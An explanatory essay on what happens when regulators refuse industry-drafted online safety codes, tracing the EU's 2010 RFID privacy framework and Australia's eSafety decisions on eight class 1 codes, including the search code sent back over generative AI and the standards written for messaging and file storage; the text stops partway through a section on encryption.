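# What happens when regulators reject industry-drafted online safety and AI codes

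## What an industry code is, and how a regulator can refuse one

In co-regulation, industry or another private body writes detailed rules under a law, and a public authority approves or oversees them. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, already counted British financial services and price scanning in Australian supermarkets as examples. Australia and the European Union have since used versions of co-regulation for online safety, disinformation and artificial intelligence.

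The document that industry drafts is usually a code. In Australia, "industry code" is a legal term. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft the code, and it becomes enforceable once the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), registers it. The EU codes on disinformation and on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, are voluntary. A company that agrees to follow all or part of one is called a signatory.

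Ofcom, the British communications regulator, placed co-regulation on a scale in *Initial assessments of when to adopt self- or co-regulation* (2016). The scale runs from no regulation to self-regulation without formal oversight, then co-regulation with some statutory control, and finally full statutory intervention.

| | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
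| Self-regulation | Industry | Industry | Industry |
| Co-regulation | Industry or another private body | A public authority | A public authority, industry, or both |
| Direct regulation | A legislature or regulator | A legislature or government | A public authority |

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom drafts the codes of practice itself, so it has no industry text to refuse. Companies can object to a draft when Ofcom consults on it, and they can choose other ways of meeting their legal duties. Ofcom then sends the draft to the government, which lays it before Parliament, where either House can block it.

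### From request to enforcement

Industry-drafted codes tend to go through the same stages. A regulator or government asks for a code, usually with a deadline and some statement of what it expects. An industry association writes a draft, invites public comment, revises the draft and submits it. The regulator's staff assess it against the legal test (in Australia, chiefly whether it provides "appropriate community safeguards"), and the regulator decides whether to accept it. If the code takes effect, enforcement follows, which can mean court-ordered penalties under a binding code or little more than bad publicity under a voluntary one.

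This cycle involves three powers, and a public authority can hold one without the others. Drafting power is control over the wording of the text submitted for approval. Refusal power is the legal power to deny a draft the status its drafters seek, such as registration or endorsement. Replacement power is the legal power to impose the authority's own rules if a code is missing or inadequate.

Australian law lets eSafety refuse an industry code and replace it with its own rules, called industry standards. Under Article 45 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission encourages and supports voluntary codes of conduct but cannot write one in industry's place. Article 56 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission issue common rules if the code for general-purpose AI is late or inadequate.

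Of the three powers, drafting is the hardest to attribute from the statute alone. A regulator that can only refuse a code may still choose much of its wording if it explains precisely what it would accept.

### The forms a rejection can take

Only one of the following is a refusal on paper.

- Formal refusal. The authority decides against the draft and gives its reasons. The code gains no legal status, and an authority with replacement power can start writing its own rules.
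- A preliminary view. Before any final decision, the authority warns in writing that it is likely to refuse the draft, and says why. Industry redrafts, and the final decision may well be an approval.
- A reserved decision. The authority neither accepts nor refuses, and asks for changes first, for example because the technology has moved on since drafting began.
- Official guidance that dictates a rewrite. The authority publishes what the next version should contain, often after judging an existing code too weak.
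- Approval with reservations. The authority accepts the text and puts on record what it still thinks is wrong with it.

A count of formal refusals will understate how often regulators push back, because the register records a warning followed by a redraft as an approval. But crediting the warning for every such redraft could overstate regulators' influence, since companies may have meant to make the change anyway.

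### The case for industry drafting, and the case against

The best-known argument for letting companies write rules is Ayres and Braithwaite's case for enforced self-regulation, a close relative of co-regulation. Each firm writes rules for itself, an agency approves them or sends them back as too weak, and breaking the approved rules is an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite treat enforced self-regulation and co-regulation as equivalent middle steps between trusting industry and commanding it. Much, but not all, of their reasoning also applies to industry-wide codes.

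Companies' technical knowledge carries over well to industry codes. Braithwaite's earlier studies of more than fifty large companies convinced him that internal company rules covered a wider range of hazards and abuses than government rules did. Governments lacked the time, research staff and political will to write rules for everything. Government rules also tend to fix the methods in use when they were written, whereas a company that finds a better way to control a risk can propose it.

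A company may also be more willing to comply with a rule it wrote, because it has a harder time dismissing that rule as foolish. Heavy outside regulation can have the opposite effect. One drug company executive in Australia told Braithwaite that catching fudged research results was the Health Department's job, not the company's. But Ayres and Braithwaite concede that a company will feel less committed to its rules if the agency vetoes the first version and settles on one the company likes less.

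Speed is a weaker argument for industry codes than for company-written rules, which, according to the book, can change quickly because one firm reaches agreement faster than a whole industry. An association drafting a code for hundreds of firms has to get them to agree. It may still be faster than a legislature, but that depends on how far its members' interests diverge.

Uniform rules have their own drawback, which Ayres and Braithwaite explain using a result from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. As a standard tightens, the cost of meeting it rises steeply while the expected penalty for ignoring it stays about the same. Firms that comply perform better, but more firms choose to risk the penalty, and past some point overall performance falls. Since that point differs from firm to firm, stricter rules for firms that can comply cheaply may protect the public better than one rule for all.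 An industry-wide code has this advantage only if it sets different duties for different kinds of service.

The objection to all this is that companies will act in their own interest. Their lawyers will study the companies' own rules more closely than any official will, and the regulator will approve some provisions before it understands their effect. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they have no satisfactory answer, except that companies find loopholes in government-written rules too. Their main protection against weak rules is a minimum standard in legislation that every rule an agency approves must meet. They would not open some limits to local negotiation at all. They argue that the permitted level of coal dust in mines should be national, and that a mine that cannot meet it should close.

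Public scrutiny is the other weak point. The paper calls for public interest groups to take part as a third party, but gives consumer representatives little chance of matching industry's technical experts on a committee that writes product standards. It sets a more modest goal of credible watchdogs that can raise an alarm when the experts and officials become too close.

Australia's own experience added to the case against relying on industry codes. The government asked Lynelle Briggs to review its online safety laws, which had relied on such codes for years. In *Report of the Statutory Review of the Enhancing Online Safety Act 2015*, Briggs (2018) found co-regulation "insufficient to address the threats of harm" and called for more "black letter law", meaning duties set out in the statute itself. She also proposed a new single code of industry practice, so she seems to have objected more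 to the weakness of the law behind the codes than to the codes themselves.

### Why the threat may matter more than its use

The theory of regulatory threats starts from the possibility that industry will exploit its freedom. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the state's options in a pyramid, from the base up: self-regulation, enforced self-regulation, direct commands with discretionary punishment, and direct commands with automatic punishment. The state begins at the base and makes clear that it will move up if industry abuses its trust. If companies believe this, most regulation stays near the bottom, where it is cheapest for both sides. Removing the options at the top makes self-regulation less likely to work.

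Part of the reasoning comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulator and firm as players who each gain from cooperating but are tempted to cheat. In such games, a player often does best with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, retaliating when the other side cheats, and forgiving as soon as it cooperates again. A regulator that sends back a weak draft with reasons, and then accepts a better one, acts in much the same way.

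The regulator must be able to carry out its threat. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only real sanction is to take a television station off the air. Hardly any offence justifies that, so stations have little reason to fear the agency's warnings, and a range of smaller sanctions would serve it better. Firms must also lose something by delaying. Langbein and Kerwin, whose work Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, found that firms often gain by holding out when a rule is negotiable, even where compliance would be worth its cost, unless holding out brings heavier penalties.

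An industry association also has little to lose by submitting a weak first draft if the regulator can only ask for another. If the regulator can impose its own rules instead, the association has more reason to submit a strong draft, especially when industry expects those rules to be stricter than anything it would have to concede in a code. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an extreme version, in which the default rules are so unattractive that every firm prefers to negotiate its own.

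Political scientists call the possibility of state intervention the "shadow of hierarchy". In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Héritier and Eckert studied environmental self-regulation in two European industrial sectors and found that the threat of legislation prompted companies to regulate themselves. Once the companies had averted legislation, however, the threat weakened, and market incentives explained the differences in how the two sectors performed. A threat can therefore lead an industry to adopt a code without ensuring that companies comply with it. A regulator's standing power to replace a code has an advantage over the threat of a new bill because it need not lapse when the code takes effect, but this helps only if the regulator is prepared to reopen a code it has already accepted.

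A credible threat can also fail. Niclas Meyer examined self-regulation in intermodal transport, the movement of freight between ships, trains and lorries. The threat did not have the effect the theory predicts, even though the European Commission's threat to legislate appeared very credible and public bodies had comparatively high control over the private process. A single case does not refute the theory, but credibility alone is evidently not enough.

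### An early refusal: RFID tags

A European case from 2010 shows what refusal can achieve when the body refusing a code cannot impose a replacement. In May 2009 the European Commission recommended that industry develop a framework for privacy impact assessments of systems using RFID (radio-frequency identification) tags, which are small chips, in shop goods or travel cards for example, that a reader can identify by radio. Operators would carry out the assessments before putting a tagging system into use. Industry was to submit the framework for endorsement to the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that brought together Europe's data protection authorities. The Working Party could withhold its endorsement but could not impose its own framework.

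Industry wrote the text, though European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, was a member of the working group that the Commission convened. According to EDRi's *Industry proposed RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework*, industry representatives made up most of the group, civil society had very few members, and people outside the drafting could comment after three of the five meetings. Industry submitted its proposal on 31 March 2010, and the Commission published it almost four weeks later.

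On 13 July 2010 the Working Party declined to endorse the proposal as it stood. EDRi's *Industry RFID PIA* (2010) set out three objections, and the Working Party's own later summary matches them:

1. Nothing in the framework required an operator to identify privacy risks, so nobody could judge whether its safeguards were adequate.
2. The framework did not deal with tags that people carry away with them, which strangers might read elsewhere.
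3. It did not address the Commission's principle that shops should deactivate tags at the point of sale, unless the customer agrees to keep them live or the assessment finds no likely threat to privacy.

The EU's network security agency, ENISA, criticised the same draft that month. It called the text a very good starting point but found no tested method of risk assessment in it.

Industry submitted a revised version on 12 January 2011, and the Working Party endorsed it on 11 February. According to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 9/2011 on the revised Industry Proposal* (2011), the changes were fundamental. A decision tree now sorted each system into one of four levels, from no assessment at level 0 to a full-scale one at levels 2 and 3. Operators then had to describe the system, identify threats with their likelihood and impact, choose controls, and document the remaining risks. They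 also had to consider tags that leave their premises. In *RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework formally adopted*, EDRi judged the result a sound basis for assessing risk, a much more favourable view than it had taken of the first draft.

IAPP's *Working party approves self regulatory proposal* (2011), a news item from the privacy professionals' association, referred to "a series of drafts" that the Working Party had rejected, but the Working Party described only one refused submission and one revision. It also credited industry with taking its comments and ENISA's into account, which makes the refusal's influence unusually easy to trace. Industry probably went along partly because the Working Party's members enforced data protection law in their own countries, so companies would otherwise have met the same objections again, case by case.

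Industry did not accept all of the Article 29 Working Party's objections. The Working Party had said in 2010 that a tag with a unique number contains personal data when a person carries it, even if nobody knows the person's name. The revised framework still placed some of these tags at level 1, which required only a small-scale assessment. The Working Party objected again, saying that most such systems belonged at level 2, but endorsed the framework. By then 21 months had passed since the Commission's recommendation, and the framework could need up to six more months to take effect.

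## Australia's codes on illegal material: two refused, one sent back over generative AI

Unlike the Article 29 Working Party in the RFID case, Australia's eSafety Commissioner can replace a code as well as refuse it. In 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, ruled on eight draft codes that together covered almost the whole online industry. She first warned that all eight were likely to fail. After industry rewrote them, she accepted five, refused two, and held one back until it dealt with generative AI.

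The codes cover what Australian law calls class 1 material, which is anything the national classification scheme has refused to classify or would refuse. It is illegal to sell, hire out, advertise or import it. The codes divide this material into class 1A, which covers child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence, and class 1B, which covers other crime and violence and drug-related material. A work with a genuine artistic, educational or scientific purpose can fall outside class 1B. Later codes aimed to keep pornography and similar material away from children.

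### The test in the Act

The Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections. Six are social media, search engines, app stores, hosting companies, internet service providers, and the makers and sellers of equipment. The other two are "relevant electronic services", which let people communicate by email, text message or chat or while playing an online game, and "designated internet services", which include most other websites and apps. The drafters also counted dating services in the first of these two and online file and photo storage in the second.

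Section 137 sets out Parliament's preference for industry drafting (Australian Government, 2021). Parliament intends bodies representing each section of the industry to develop codes, and the Commissioner to make reasonable efforts to have a code registered for each section within six months of the provisions' commencement, or a standard within twelve. The Act commenced on 23 January 2022, so these periods ended in July 2022 and January 2023, before eSafety gave its first formal opinion on any draft.

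Under section 141 the Commissioner can ask an association to develop a code, and her notice can set a deadline and list the matters the code must deal with.

Section 140 holds the test for registration. The Commissioner must be satisfied, among other things, that:

- the association represents the section of industry concerned
- the code applies to companies in that section and deals with their online activities, as the Act defines them
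- the code provides "appropriate community safeguards" for any matter of substantial relevance to the community.

The Commissioner can register a draft only if it meets these conditions, so she cannot accept a weak code merely because it is better than nothing. But the test is whether she is satisfied that the draft meets them, and the word "appropriate" leaves her a good deal of judgement. She can also decline to register a code that passes.

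According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), after refusing a code the Commissioner can determine an industry standard under section 145 if she is satisfied that one is necessary or convenient to provide appropriate community safeguards or otherwise regulate that section of the industry adequately. "Necessary or convenient" is not a demanding condition, but she must consult the public before determining a standard.

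A company faces the same sanctions whether it breaches a code or a standard: injunctions, enforceable undertakings and, as eSafety pointed out, penalties of nearly A$700,000 a day for a continuing breach. Getting its own code registered therefore gives industry control over the wording, but not lighter penalties.

### What eSafety settled before the drafting

That control was limited from the start. eSafety published a position paper in September 2021, four months before the Act commenced. According to eSafety's *Background to the Unlawful Material Codes*, the paper set out 11 policy positions on the substance, design, development and administration of the codes. It also described eSafety's preferred model, in which a code specifies outcomes and leaves companies some choice of method. It recommended that the associations deal with the most harmful material first, which they did.

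When eSafety later found the app store draft too weak on cooperation between companies, it referred the drafters back to page 70 of the paper, which gave examples of what it wanted.

On 11 April 2022 eSafety issued formal notices asking for the codes. The notices went to six associations, which formed a steering group:

- the Australian Mobile Telecommunications Association
- BSA | The Software Alliance
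- the Communications Alliance (now the Australian Telecommunications Alliance)
- the Consumer Electronics Suppliers' Association
- Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), whose field includes social media and search
- the Interactive Games and Entertainment Association.

The original deadline was 9 September 2022. In June eSafety moved it to 18 November.

The notices also listed the matters that the codes had to cover. When the associations eventually applied for registration, the numbered matters in their application were materially the same as the ones in the notices. These eight caused trouble later:

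| Matter | What the code had to achieve |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and prevent access to class 1A material, its distribution and its storage |
| 2 | Prevent or limit access to class 1B material and its distribution |
| 4 | Limit the hosting of both classes in Australia |
| 5 | Get companies to work with each other on removing material and accounts |
| 6 | Get companies to communicate and cooperate with eSafety, including on complaints |
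| 7 | Give people tools and information to limit their own exposure and their children's |
| 10 | Publish clear policies and safety information |
| 11 | Report annually on the material and on compliance with the code |

eSafety chose the headings, and industry wrote the text under them as numbered "minimum compliance measures". Common provisions, called the "head terms", applied to all eight codes. The Communications Alliance helped write every code and was the sole author of the one for internet service providers. All six associations worked on the code for designated internet services.

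eSafety did not then wait quietly for the result. It worked with the associations from mid-2021 and commented on early versions, and the associations did not always take its advice. They held a public consultation in September 2022 and submitted all eight drafts on 18 November.

### The February warning

On 9 February 2023 Inman Grant wrote to the associations about each draft separately. The letter on social media, eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), follows the same pattern as the others. She had not yet decided, but her preliminary view was that the draft did not meet the test, and she intended to write a standard if she refused it. The associations could amend the draft or explain why it was good enough as written, but she did not promise to register an amended version. In a public statement, eSafety called this a "final opportunity".

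The public could not yet read the drafts she was criticising. According to InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns*, the Greens senator David Shoebridge pressed for their release and called industry's reluctance an "embarrassing irony", since big tech's lack of transparency was a large part of the problem. The associations published the drafts on 22 February. They also asked for more time to consult, and eSafety extended the deadline for new drafts from 9 to 31 March. Access Now's *Submission on the Revised Draft Industry Codes, under the Online Safety Act* (2023) shows that the associations held another round of consultation in March. By then, outside groups could compare industry's text with the regulator's objections, which they could not have done in September.

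The letters give the matters on which each draft failed. For equipment, the count comes from InnovationAus.

| Code | Associations drafting | Matters failed in February 2023 | Wrong definition of users | Decision of 31 May–1 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 2 | 1, 4, 11 | Yes | Registered |
| Relevant electronic services (messaging, email, games, dating) | 5 | 1, 2, 6, 11 | Yes | Refused |
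| Designated internet services (websites, apps, file storage) | 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 11 | Yes | Refused, on 1, 2 and 4 |
| Search engines | 2 | 1, 11 | Yes | Reserved |
| App stores | 3 | 1, 5, 11 | Yes | Registered |
| Hosting | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 11 | No | Registered |
| Internet service providers | 1 | 7, 10, 11 | Yes | Registered |
| Equipment | 4 | Eight matters | Yes | Registered |

eSafety found problems with the reporting terms in every draft. Companies that had to report only on request typically had six months to respond. A code took effect six months after registration, and no report could fall due in the twelve months after that, so eSafety would have waited at least 18 months from registration for its first report. It thought this would leave it with too little information for the first review of the codes, and asked that companies respond within two months instead of six.

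Several drafts required companies to have policies but not to apply them. Hosting companies, for example, had to have terms "in place" against illegal material and procedures "in place" for breaches. Inman Grant objected that a host could comply by publishing the documents and doing nothing more. She wanted a duty to apply or enforce them, but said hosts could still choose a proportionate response, without having to cut off a customer every time.

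The associations had already resisted this idea in the app store code. In its comments on earlier versions, eSafety had asked what a store would do when an app developer broke Australian content laws. The associations replied that requiring enforcement risked being too prescriptive and would interfere with the parties' freedom to contract. eSafety repeated the request in February. It also wanted more detail on how stores would review apps before release. The draft required a review only "to the extent reasonably practicable" and did not specify what the review should cover, although most stores already had review policies that did.

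Internet service providers had different complaints. eSafety wanted them to tell customers about content filters at or close to the point of sale, when people are most likely to take one up. The Communications Alliance worried about "information overload" and said that providers had little expertise in filters and that developing them was expensive. Inman Grant thought a link to fuller information would deal with the overload. On the cost, she asked only that large providers, such as those with over a million users, monitor developments in filtering technology.

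Most awkwardly for industry, eSafety found that the social media, messaging and file storage drafts all fell short of the Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse, which companies including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed since 2020. The principles include combating the spread of new abuse material and investing in better tools. The obvious explanation is that nobody can fine a company for breaking a voluntary principle. But their endorsement weakens any suggestion that eSafety was asking for things the large companies thought unreasonable in themselves.

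eSafety also objected to parts of the head terms. One clause protected companies from any duty that would make encryption "or other information security measures" less effective, and eSafety thought those last words could excuse almost anything. Other clauses exempted conduct that would break another law. eSafety preferred companies to raise a legal conflict when a real one arose, and to look for another way of meeting the duty.

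Another worry was that companies would assess their own risk. Most of the heavier duties applied only to services in the top risk tier, and under several codes each company worked out its own tier from a list of factors with no fixed weights. A company that underestimated its risk would avoid those duties, and eSafety would find it hard to prove the company wrong.

### "Australian end-users" and "end-users in Australia"

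Seven of the eight drafts also had a fault in their scope. Sections 134 and 135 of the Act define the regulated activities mostly by reference to services provided to "end-users in Australia". These drafts instead applied to services provided to "Australian end-users", which the head terms defined as people ordinarily resident in Australia. They would therefore have excluded a tourist using social media in Sydney but covered a Sydney resident on holiday in Bali.

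The two groups overlap almost completely, but eSafety considered the concepts "materially different". As a result, a code probably did not apply to the section of industry that the Act describes, so it failed a separate condition in section 140 regardless of how good its safeguards were. The internet service provider draft had a similar fault, because the Act refers to "customers in Australia" for that section. The hosting draft did not have this problem, because the Act defines hosting by where the material is, regardless of who views it.

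The associations fixed this problem in all seven drafts with one amendment to the shared head terms. They kept the words "Australian end-user" but changed the definition in clause 2 to mean an end-user in Australia. eSafety noted the change in its reasons for registering the equipment and internet service provider codes. This amendment is the easiest change to trace to the February letters, and probably the least burdensome for industry.

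### What industry had conceded by May

The associations submitted new versions of all eight codes on 31 March. Two months later eSafety decided to register five of them. These went onto the register on 16 June and took effect on 16 December 2023.

The changes are clearest in the social media code. In the November draft, only "very large" services in the top tier had to look for known (already identified) pro-terror material. In February eSafety asked for this duty to cover every service in the top tier. For child abuse, the draft's duty to invest in detection covered only known material, and eSafety wanted it to cover newly created material as well. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) shows that the associations conceded both points. Under the registered code, all top-tier services must have systems to detect known child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. They must also act to disrupt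 or detect new material and invest in ways to do so.

The duty to look for known material still applies only to the top tier. Under the code, that tier is broadly expected to contain services with over 3 million Australian users and 30 million worldwide, such as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok. A service in the middle tier does not have to look for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, but must remove it within 24 hours after it is identified.

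eSafety also kept self-assessment. It accepted that there was "some uncertainty" in how companies would apply the risk criteria, but on balance it considered the flexibility appropriate for such a varied group of services and registered the code. A service that falls between two tiers must apply the higher one, and eSafety can ask a middle-tier service to show its assessment.

The equipment draft had failed on eight matters in February, more than any other draft, but eSafety registered the new version in May. Under that code, the makers of phones and similar devices must now report to eSafety every year. Suppliers must give buyers safety information at or around the time of sale, and operating systems on children's devices must default to the most restrictive privacy and location settings. eSafety also registered the codes for internet service providers, hosting services and app stores. Industry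 may not have accepted every request as written, since the letters allowed it to defend its text, but eSafety had to be satisfied that each code's safeguards were appropriate before registering it.

The February letters probably helped a fair amount, because the same advice, given informally, had not been enough. On app stores, eSafety had raised the issue of enforcement during drafting and the associations had argued against it. They did not submit a text that eSafety would register until the commissioner had put her objections in writing and named a standard as the alternative.

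### File storage and the privacy objection

The same threat did not work for designated internet services. Industry had changed its position enough by May for eSafety to drop its objections on cooperation between companies (Matter 5) and on reporting (Matter 11). eSafety's remaining objections concerned one kind of service, online file and photo storage, which the code calls "end-user managed hosting".

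eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for this code identifies three omissions:

1. Storage services did not have to detect and remove known child sexual abuse material or known pro-terror material.
2. They did not have to take action or invest in order to disrupt and deter such material, including newly created child abuse material.
3. A storage service that considered itself unable to review reported files did not have to enforce its own policies against them.

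All three counted against the code on Matters 1 and 4, and the third also counted against it on Matter 2. The code did require the riskiest websites, such as those for pornography or "gore", to look for known child abuse material. eSafety supported that duty but objected that it did not extend to storage.

The usual way to find known material is hash matching. An organisation with legal authority to view abuse material, often a non-government body working internationally, examines an image or video and confirms what it is. Software then turns the file into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and the organisation adds the hash to a database that companies can use. When somebody uploads a file, the company's software calculates its hash and compares it with the database. If there is a match, the company can stop the file from spreading, and nobody has to look at the files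 that do not match.

The technique was already common. In February eSafety had noted that over 200 organisations used PhotoDNA, a matching tool. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States has the largest database of child abuse hashes. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism had the only database of terrorist content hashes then open to multiple companies.

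Hash matching cannot find an image that nobody has identified before, so eSafety wanted the separate duty to invest. It accepted that many automated tools for finding new material had not yet been effectively tested and deployed at scale, so it did not ask storage companies to catch all such material straight away.

The associations told eSafety that they could not agree to its approach "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". The privacy concern is understandable, because people keep family photographs, medical letters and work documents in online storage that they mostly don't intend to show strangers. A duty to detect known illegal material means that software checks everyone's files to find the few people who store it.

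eSafety accepted that users expect privacy in their storage, but gave several reasons why this should not decide the matter. Hash matching, it said, does not review the actual content of a file and produces very few false matches. The children in the images have a privacy interest too, and every new copy infringes it. Storage is also less private in practice than it sounds, because offenders share log-in details and use an account to distribute material. Research that eSafety cited found image hosts and online storage sites to be the types of site that distributors of child abuse imagery abused most often. Finally, many services were already using such tools, including some of the main storage companies, and there were options for smaller firms.

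The last argument is the hardest for industry to answer. If large storage companies already match hashes, privacy cannot be an absolute barrier, and differences between services are a reason to allow exceptions, not to leave out the duty. The argument from the technology is less complete, because it shows that hash matching intrudes much less than a human reviewer would, but accuracy and discretion will not satisfy someone who objects to any automatic search of private files. For the low error rate, eSafety relied on congressional testimony by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who is an expert on the subject but not a disinterested one, since he helped develop PhotoDNA.

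On the third omission, eSafety agreed that some providers may be unable to tell for certain whether they are storing class 1 material. But it feared that companies would treat their present design as fixed and so excuse themselves from feasible changes. A company that cannot open a file can still make enquiries about a suspected breach or warn the user, and eSafety thought a code should commit companies to such steps.

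The associations can't have been surprised by this. In the February letter, the regulator had asked for nearly all of it and told them that a refusal would lead to a standard. That credible threat of replacement got industry to give way on the lesser points but not on the central one. One possible reason is the number of associations that had to agree. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) observed that the two refused codes covered the two broadest categories of service. Those codes also had the most associations behind them, six and five, while no code that passed had more than four. When so many interests have to approve a text, the least willing can hold it back. Some companies may also have preferred to be ordered to search private files than to volunteer to do it. Both explanations fit the outcome, but they are only guesses.

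### Why eSafety refused the messaging code

eSafety refused the relevant electronic services code on the same legal ground, that it did not provide appropriate community safeguards. In February, eSafety had asked for more changes to this draft than to most of the others.

The November draft required only very large services in the top risk tier to detect known child abuse material. eSafety wanted the duty to apply to every top-tier service, and to "closed communication" services and encrypted services, which the draft treated separately. eSafety made the same request for known pro-terror material.

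It also found that closed and encrypted services had no duty to enforce their own rules against illegal material. Other services had to act on breaches involving child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, but not on the rest of class 1A, such as extreme violence. eSafety said this would undermine its power to order the removal of any class 1 material within 24 hours.

The code required companies to invest in safe design to support their "compliance with this Code". Because it did not require them to look for new abuse material, they had no duty to invest in finding it. Dating, closed and encrypted services were exempt even from this limited duty. eSafety asked for continuing investment, including from those services, in detecting all class 1A material.

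The remaining requests were smaller. Under Matter 2, eSafety wanted the code to mention class 1B material by name. Under Matter 6, it wanted closed communication services to tell it about new features that might change their risk, and it wanted to delete an exception for confidential information. Another clause already required eSafety to keep such information confidential, so the exception only allowed companies to withhold it. eSafety also wanted the very large services to have to identify themselves to it.

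Encryption made this code harder than the one for file storage. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company cannot simply compare messages passing through its servers with a database. eSafety acknowledged that encrypted services, and services that run over phone carriers' networks, were limited in what technology they could use. It replied that it had asked for "systems, processes and/or technologies", which left each company to choose. That wording did not identify a process that would find a known image in a message the company cannot read. The question came up again as the main dispute over the standards.

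The new definition of users in the head terms applied to this code too, so some of the February objections had certainly been resolved by May. The objection about detection probably remained. The lack of detection duties was the main reason eSafety refused the file storage rules on the same day, and when it wrote its own standard for messaging services, it included duties to detect known material.

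### The search engine code and generative AI

The search engine draft had failed on only two matters in February, fewer than any other draft, but it was the last code to be registered.

The first measure in the associations' November 2022 draft required search companies to make "ongoing investments" in improving their algorithms. A company could comply by regularly testing its algorithms and publishing information about how it indexes web pages. Inman Grant objected that a company could run the tests and then change nothing. She asked for a clearer commitment to investment, and for reports within two months with figures on complaints and on reports of illegal material.

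Both the draft and her letter were written on the assumption that a search engine finds and ranks other people's pages, but that was already changing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve days after the associations submitted their drafts. Microsoft announced a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023, two days before Inman Grant sent her letter, which does not mention generative AI.

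A search engine with generative AI can create new text and images on request. Rules about indexing and ranking do not cover that output, because it may never have existed on any web page. Hash matching would also miss a newly generated image, as it misses a new photograph, because it detects only known images. A code limited to search results could therefore have set strict rules for links to abuse material without affecting a tool on the same page that could produce such material.

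On 1 June 2023 eSafety reserved its decision, saying the code did not sufficiently capture the proposed changes to search engines. It asked the associations for a new version and gave them feedback while they wrote it. They submitted it on 14 August, and on 7 September eSafety decided to register it.

According to eSafety, the August text addressed the risk from generative AI. The code changed as follows between November 2022 and September 2023.

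| Subject | Industry's earlier text | What eSafety asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered (clause 2) | People ordinarily resident in Australia | End-users in Australia (February) | The associations changed the definition in the head terms |
| Investment (measure 1) | Publish information on indexing; test algorithms | A clearer commitment to ongoing investment (February) | Not among eSafety's stated reasons for reserving its decision |
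| Reports (measure 18) | Six months to answer; steps taken, reasons, volume of the worst material | Two months to answer; wider data, including complaints (February) | Not among eSafety's stated reasons for reserving its decision |
| Generative AI | Not sufficiently covered | A revised code that deals with it (June) | The August text covered it |

Of the changes to the eight codes, industry is least likely to have made this one without eSafety. In March, while search companies were publicly announcing AI features, the associations submitted a complete code without adequate provision for AI. eSafety decided that there would be new clauses, and the associations wrote them, with comments from eSafety before the formal submission. eSafety did not need to issue a new notice on AI first, because Matter 1, which covers systems to prevent access to class 1A material, was broad enough to include material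 that a search engine makes itself.

eSafety could have refused the search code in June and written a standard. Reserving the decision was faster. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* gives 12 September 2023 as the date of registration, and the code took effect six months later, in March 2024. The services covered by the two refused codes had no equivalent rules until the standards took effect on 22 December 2024.

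## The standards Australia's regulator wrote in place of the refused codes

After refusing two industry-drafted codes on 31 May 2023, eSafety wrote the rules for the services they covered itself. It published drafts of two industry standards in November 2023 and registered the final versions on 21 June 2024. The Relevant Electronic Services Standard (the messaging standard) covers messaging, email, online gaming and dating services. The Designated Internet Services Standard (the internet services standard) covers websites, apps, file storage and some generative AI services.

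### How much of industry's text survived

eSafety did not start from nothing. According to eSafety's *Draft Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2023), a fact sheet on the messaging draft, it used parts of the refused code "as an initial basis". It kept parts of the head terms, the general approach to service categories and risk tiers, and various definitions and compliance measures. It changed the format to suit legislation and moved guidance and examples into separate documents.

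eSafety gave no figure for how much wording it kept, and it had some reason to stress continuity, since it was asking the same companies for comments. The final text bears it out in part. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) still sorts services into risk tiers and still calls file storage "end-user managed hosting", as industry had. It also relies on industry's registered hosting code to mark where its own scope ends.

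The larger changes came in the clauses that eSafety had objected to.

| Subject | Industry's refused draft | eSafety's draft, November 2023 | Final standard, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging categories | By type and risk, with a separate category for end-to-end encrypted services | Broadly the same, without the encrypted category | Open and closed messaging merged into one category |
| Messaging: detecting known child abuse and pro-terror material | Encrypted services exempt | Duty where "technically feasible" | Duty kept, with more exceptions, including for encryption |
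| File storage: detecting known child abuse material | No duty | Duty where technically feasible | Duty kept, with the same exceptions as for messaging |
| File storage: detecting known pro-terror material | No duty | Duty where technically feasible | For files at rest, only if the provider suspects the user and several people have accessed the account |
| File storage: disrupting and deterring such material | No duty | Duty | Duty kept, in proportion to the risk |
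| Which rules cover a service with several functions | "Predominant purpose" | "Predominant functionality" | Predominant purpose for internet services; no test for messaging |

The last row shows industry wording that eSafety dropped and then restored. The head terms assigned each service to a code by its main purpose. eSafety's draft classified services by what they could do, but companies found the old test clearer and asked for it back. eSafety restored it for internet services but deleted the test altogether from the messaging standard, which later led to a court case with X.

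eSafety also gave ground on reporting. In February 2023 it had complained that industry's reporting terms would leave it short of information, and its messaging draft required annual reports from higher-risk services. The final standard requires a report only when eSafety asks for one. eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2024) explained that this would make reporting more targeted. Other changes made the rules stricter. A user who reports illegal material to a higher-risk service can now ask for a review, for example, and the person who handled the original report cannot carry it out.

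### The encryption clause

Industry's messaging code would have exempted all end-to-end encrypted services from detecting known material. eSafety dropped the exemption because it was so broad that these services would have had no duty to check even the parts they could read.

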